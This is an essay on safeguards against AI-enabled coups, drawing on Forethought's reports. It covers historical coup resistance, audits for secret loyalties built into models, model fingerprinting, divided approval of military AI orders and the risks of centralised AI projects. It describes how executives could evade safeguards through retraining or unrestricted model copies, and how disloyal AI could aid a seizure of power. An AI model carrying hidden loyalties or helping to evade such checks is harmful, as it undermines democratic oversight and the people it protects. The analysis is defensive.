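On 13 March 1920, soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers began a general strike, civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and he gave up after five days. In April 1961, French generals took control of Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle told the troops by radio not to obey the generals, many conscripts complied, and the revolt collapsed within days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the troops never stormed the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were holding out.

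A monograph by Stephen Zunes (2017) examines eight coup attempts that popular resistance defeated, including Bolivia in 1978 and Burkina Faso in 2015, and four that it failed to stop, according to a summary on civilresistance.info, a guide to research on nonviolent action. Zunes chose these cases to study resistance, so the share of successes doesn't show how often resistance defeats coups in general.

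It is also hard to say how much ordinary people contributed. According to civilresistance.info's annotated bibliography, *Civil Resistance to Military Coups*, the journalist Jonathan Steele's eyewitness account of the 1991 coup stresses the plotters' inefficiency and says that few people answered Yeltsin's call for a general strike. John Talbott's history of the Algerian war notes that the French left and de Gaulle both claimed credit for ending the 1961 revolt.

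AI is likely to replace clerks before infantry, so for some years a plotter may be able to ignore a refusal by civil servants, like the one Kapp faced, but not one by soldiers, like the one in Algiers. Defenders who want a coup to fail within days should pay particular attention to how soldiers would learn that the lawful government was still giving orders. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that developers build communication tools that would work even against advanced AI censorship.

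### Safeguards before a seizure

Most detailed proposals for preventing an AI-enabled coup would take effect before anyone attempts one. Forethought's April 2025 report recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, as officials might refuse an illegal order. But during a constitutional crisis both sides may claim to be acting legally, and some useful preparations for a coup may be legal. A request for lobbying advice, for example, looks innocent without the context of the hundred requests before it. Forethought therefore also wants companies to keep usage records and review them for suspicious patterns.

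A company's chief executive could try to get around these rules by ordering staff to retrain the system or by using a copy without the rules. Forethought suggests that companies avoid making such copies or require several people to approve their use. These limits would be hard to enforce, because researchers routinely retrain models, and any retraining could weaken the rules.

Auditors could look for secret loyalties if they had access to the model's inner workings, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code. The company could also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store copies in several safe places. If the model's fingerprint later failed to match the stored copies, people would know that somebody had altered the model. This check would not reveal a loyalty that was already there when the company took the fingerprint. A chief executive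 could refuse to admit auditors, but the refusal would be a warning, provided that customers or regulators were willing to act on it.

Buying military AI from several suppliers would stop one corrupt developer from controlling the whole force, but it could make a smaller betrayal more likely. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of secretly building in loyalty to its own chief executive, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that the entire force is disloyal. With three, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one part is disloyal rises to 27%. Using several suppliers is therefore safer only if the loyal machines would resist the disloyal ones. If they would stand aside, as many armies have during coups, a single disloyal part might be enough to seize power.

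A head of state could later move all purchases to one favoured supplier. But replacing an army's equipment takes years, and other suppliers would have a strong financial reason to complain.

Sharing access to advanced AI would help other people detect and resist a plot. Forethought recommends giving the public access to most planning and strategy tools, and giving cyberattack tools first to the people who defend critical systems. It also recommends that several government bodies oversee the most dangerous abilities. A plotter can't easily take back what he has already shared, but he can keep the next model to himself, so sharing protects people only if it continues with each new model.

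Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but gives good reasons to adopt them anyway. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement. A leader would find it harder to justify dropping a safeguard that barely slows anyone's work. And many people who would take power if it were easy might never try if they first had to spend months dismantling controls. These arguments are most convincing for opportunists. A leader who had already decided to seize power might remove the safeguards one by one, though each removal would give other people another chance to notice.

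### Safeguards during consolidation

A new ruler can cancel a law much faster than he can build a factory or train an army. Safeguards are therefore most likely to survive a seizure of power if they depend on things he can't change by decree.

Divided control of military AI is partly of this kind. Forethought recommends sending orders through several officers, or requiring several senior officials to approve them, possibly with a veto for judges. If a major order or software update needed five approvals out of seven, any three officials could block it. After a coup, the ruler could replace those officials, but this would help him only if the machines accepted the new officials' approvals. He could also threaten the existing officials. To resist that, a country would need some approvers outside his reach, such as foreigners, but few governments would let foreigners veto the use of their army.

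The Quebec Agreement of 1943 is a partial precedent. Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent, and Forethought mentions the agreement as a model for sharing decisions about AI. But it was only a promise, and the United States, which built the bombs, could have ignored it. Machines built to act only with both countries' approval would be more reliable, as long as neither country could reprogram them alone.

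People whose jobs a ruler can't quickly automate would have some power over him. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that rules to preserve jobs, such as requiring a person to supervise each task a robot performs, could delay a fully automated economy. A new ruler could quickly abolish such a rule, so it would protect people only if the country had not yet built machines that could work unsupervised, because he would then still need the supervisors.

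This suggests keeping people in a few essential jobs, such as repairing military robots or running power stations, and not developing full replacements for them. Doing so would cost money every year, and a country that feared war might refuse. The workers could also abuse their position, as any small group can when a state depends on it.

Pressure from other states is harder for a ruler to remove. MacAskill points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and that new chip factories take a long time to build. He suggests that American allies strengthen their position by building more data centres and chip factories of their own. This would limit an American coup leader as well as a foreign one. But a coup leader could prepare by stockpiling chips, and might respond to an embargo by threatening the countries that imposed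 it.

Boese and colleagues found that declining democracies survive more often when their neighbours are democratic, which gives this idea limited support. But most of the declining democracies were much weaker than the most powerful states of their time, and pressure that worked on Benin might not work on a ruler with the world's best AI.

### Safeguards before entrenchment

Expiry dates could stop temporary arrangements from becoming permanent, but a ruler who controls the legislature can keep renewing them. Expiry dates would be more useful if they were built into AI systems. For example, a state could build military AI that stopped accepting orders from the president unless the legislature and the highest court renewed his authority each year. To get around this, he would have to control both bodies or remove the limit from the software. The drawback is that a dispute at home might disable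 the army in the middle of a war.

A country could also forbid its government from giving AI systems instructions that no later government can change. This rule would be easy to break secretly, because only an inspection would reveal a violation. Other countries would have a reason to ask for inspections, since a rival's AI army with permanent instructions would threaten them too. But a ruler would probably refuse to let foreigners examine his weapons, and they couldn't force a strong enough ruler to allow it.

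A country or company with a brief lead could use space to gain lasting superiority without attacking anyone. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so whoever captured a large share of it could outgrow everyone else. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests requiring international approval for large claims on resources in the solar system and for travel beyond it. Such rules could be designed to take effect only once AI began to improve itself very rapidly, or once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He thinks such clauses might now meet little resistance in a new law or treaty, because few officials expect rapid expansion into space soon.

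The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming the Moon and other celestial bodies as territory, but MacAskill considers it unclear which private uses of their resources would violate it. A state can also leave the treaty with a year's notice. A ruler who was far ahead would probably ignore any such rule, so it would have to work by giving other states an agreed reason to act while they could still catch up. It also would not prevent entrenchment on Earth, which may not require space resources.

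### What is in force in late 2026

The main protections that directly address AI helping someone seize power are rules that AI companies have written for themselves. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that forbids its Claude models to help any person or group try to take illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks them to. But Anthropic can change this document, whereas a commander can't quickly change a soldier's conscience. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models don't fully follow the constitution.

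Outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos, mostly measure what models can do. Their tests can alert a government to a dangerous new ability, but they do not show whom the model would obey in a coup or whether the company has given one executive an unrestricted copy.

In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, which could make it harder for a chief executive to act alone. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. Trump also said he would choose the person who oversees it, which makes it a poor safeguard against a president.

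Binding law leaves a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act carries large fines, but it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which matter most in a military takeover. Every country already forbids coups, but plotters who succeed have little reason to fear punishment under the legal system they have overthrown.

### Whether to concentrate on prevention

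The historical figures suggest that prevention offers the best chance, since democracies seldom began a serious decline but also seldom stopped one once it had begun. They often recovered after a breakdown, but mostly with the help of people whom AI might replace. Before a seizure, legislators can still pass laws and engineers can refuse to build secret loyalties into AI systems. People who try to act at that stage and fail also lose their careers more often than their lives.

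Prevention is also easy to neglect because it has to work everywhere, every year, against a danger that may never appear. No set of safeguards will stop every attempt, and prevention comes too late for people who already live under dictators. For them, the useful measures are those that weaken consolidation or delay entrenchment.

Preparing to reverse a seizure of power can be worthwhile even if reversal seldom succeeds, because much of the preparation is cheap. Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of a seizure that would do 1,000 units of harm. Safeguards that cost 1 unit a year halve that chance, preventing 5 units of expected harm a year. The country could also spend 0.1 units a year on backup communications and on training officials to refuse illegal orders. Suppose this raises the chance of reversing a seizure by 10 percentage points, and a reversal prevents 800 units of harm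 because the rest has already been done. Since the safeguards have cut the yearly chance of a seizure to 0.5%, the preparation prevents 0.4 units of expected harm a year. The safeguards prevent harm worth five times their cost and the preparation four times, so the country should do both.

These figures are invented, and preparation would help much less if the ruler's machines could do the work of everyone who refused to help him. But preparation might also deter an attempt, because a plotter who expects to lose power within a month has less reason to risk his life to seize it.

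Most measures that could help reverse a seizure of power have to be in place beforehand. A legislature can't divide control of a robot army that has already surrounded it, and rebuilding a trained workforce takes longer than a week. So even if a ruler is easiest to stop during consolidation, much of the work should happen before the seizure.

### Safeguards that centralise power

Some measures to make AI safer could make a takeover easier. For example, a government might merge all advanced AI work into one project to protect it from theft and slow it down when necessary. Suppose the project worked as intended and cut the chance of a takeover by outsiders from 4% to 1%, but raised the chance of a takeover by its own leaders from 1% to 5%. If the two can't both happen, the total risk would rise from 5% to 6%.

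Forethought recommends avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and designing any such project to resist a coup. MacAskill also worries that a project controlling superintelligence could gradually become something like a world government. If one country has to lead, he prefers that several of its companies or a coalition of democracies share the lead. A project run by many countries would spread control further, but the United States and China currently seem very unlikely to join one together.

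Smaller safeguards have the same problem. Strict security can keep spies away from a powerful model, but it also leaves fewer employees who could notice an executive misusing the model. Records of how people use AI could reveal a plot, but a president could also use them to learn his opponents' plans. An agency that can shut down any AI system could stop a coup, but someone who captured the agency could disable everyone else's defences before attempting one.

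Designers can reduce this danger by separating the power to detect a problem from the power to act on it. An auditor could have full access to a model but no authority to change it, and would report to the legislature, the courts and several political parties. Shutting the model down could require two of those bodies to agree. That delay might be dangerous if the model were about to cause a disaster, so a society more afraid of runaway AI than of its own leaders might reasonably choose a faster process that requires fewer people to agree.
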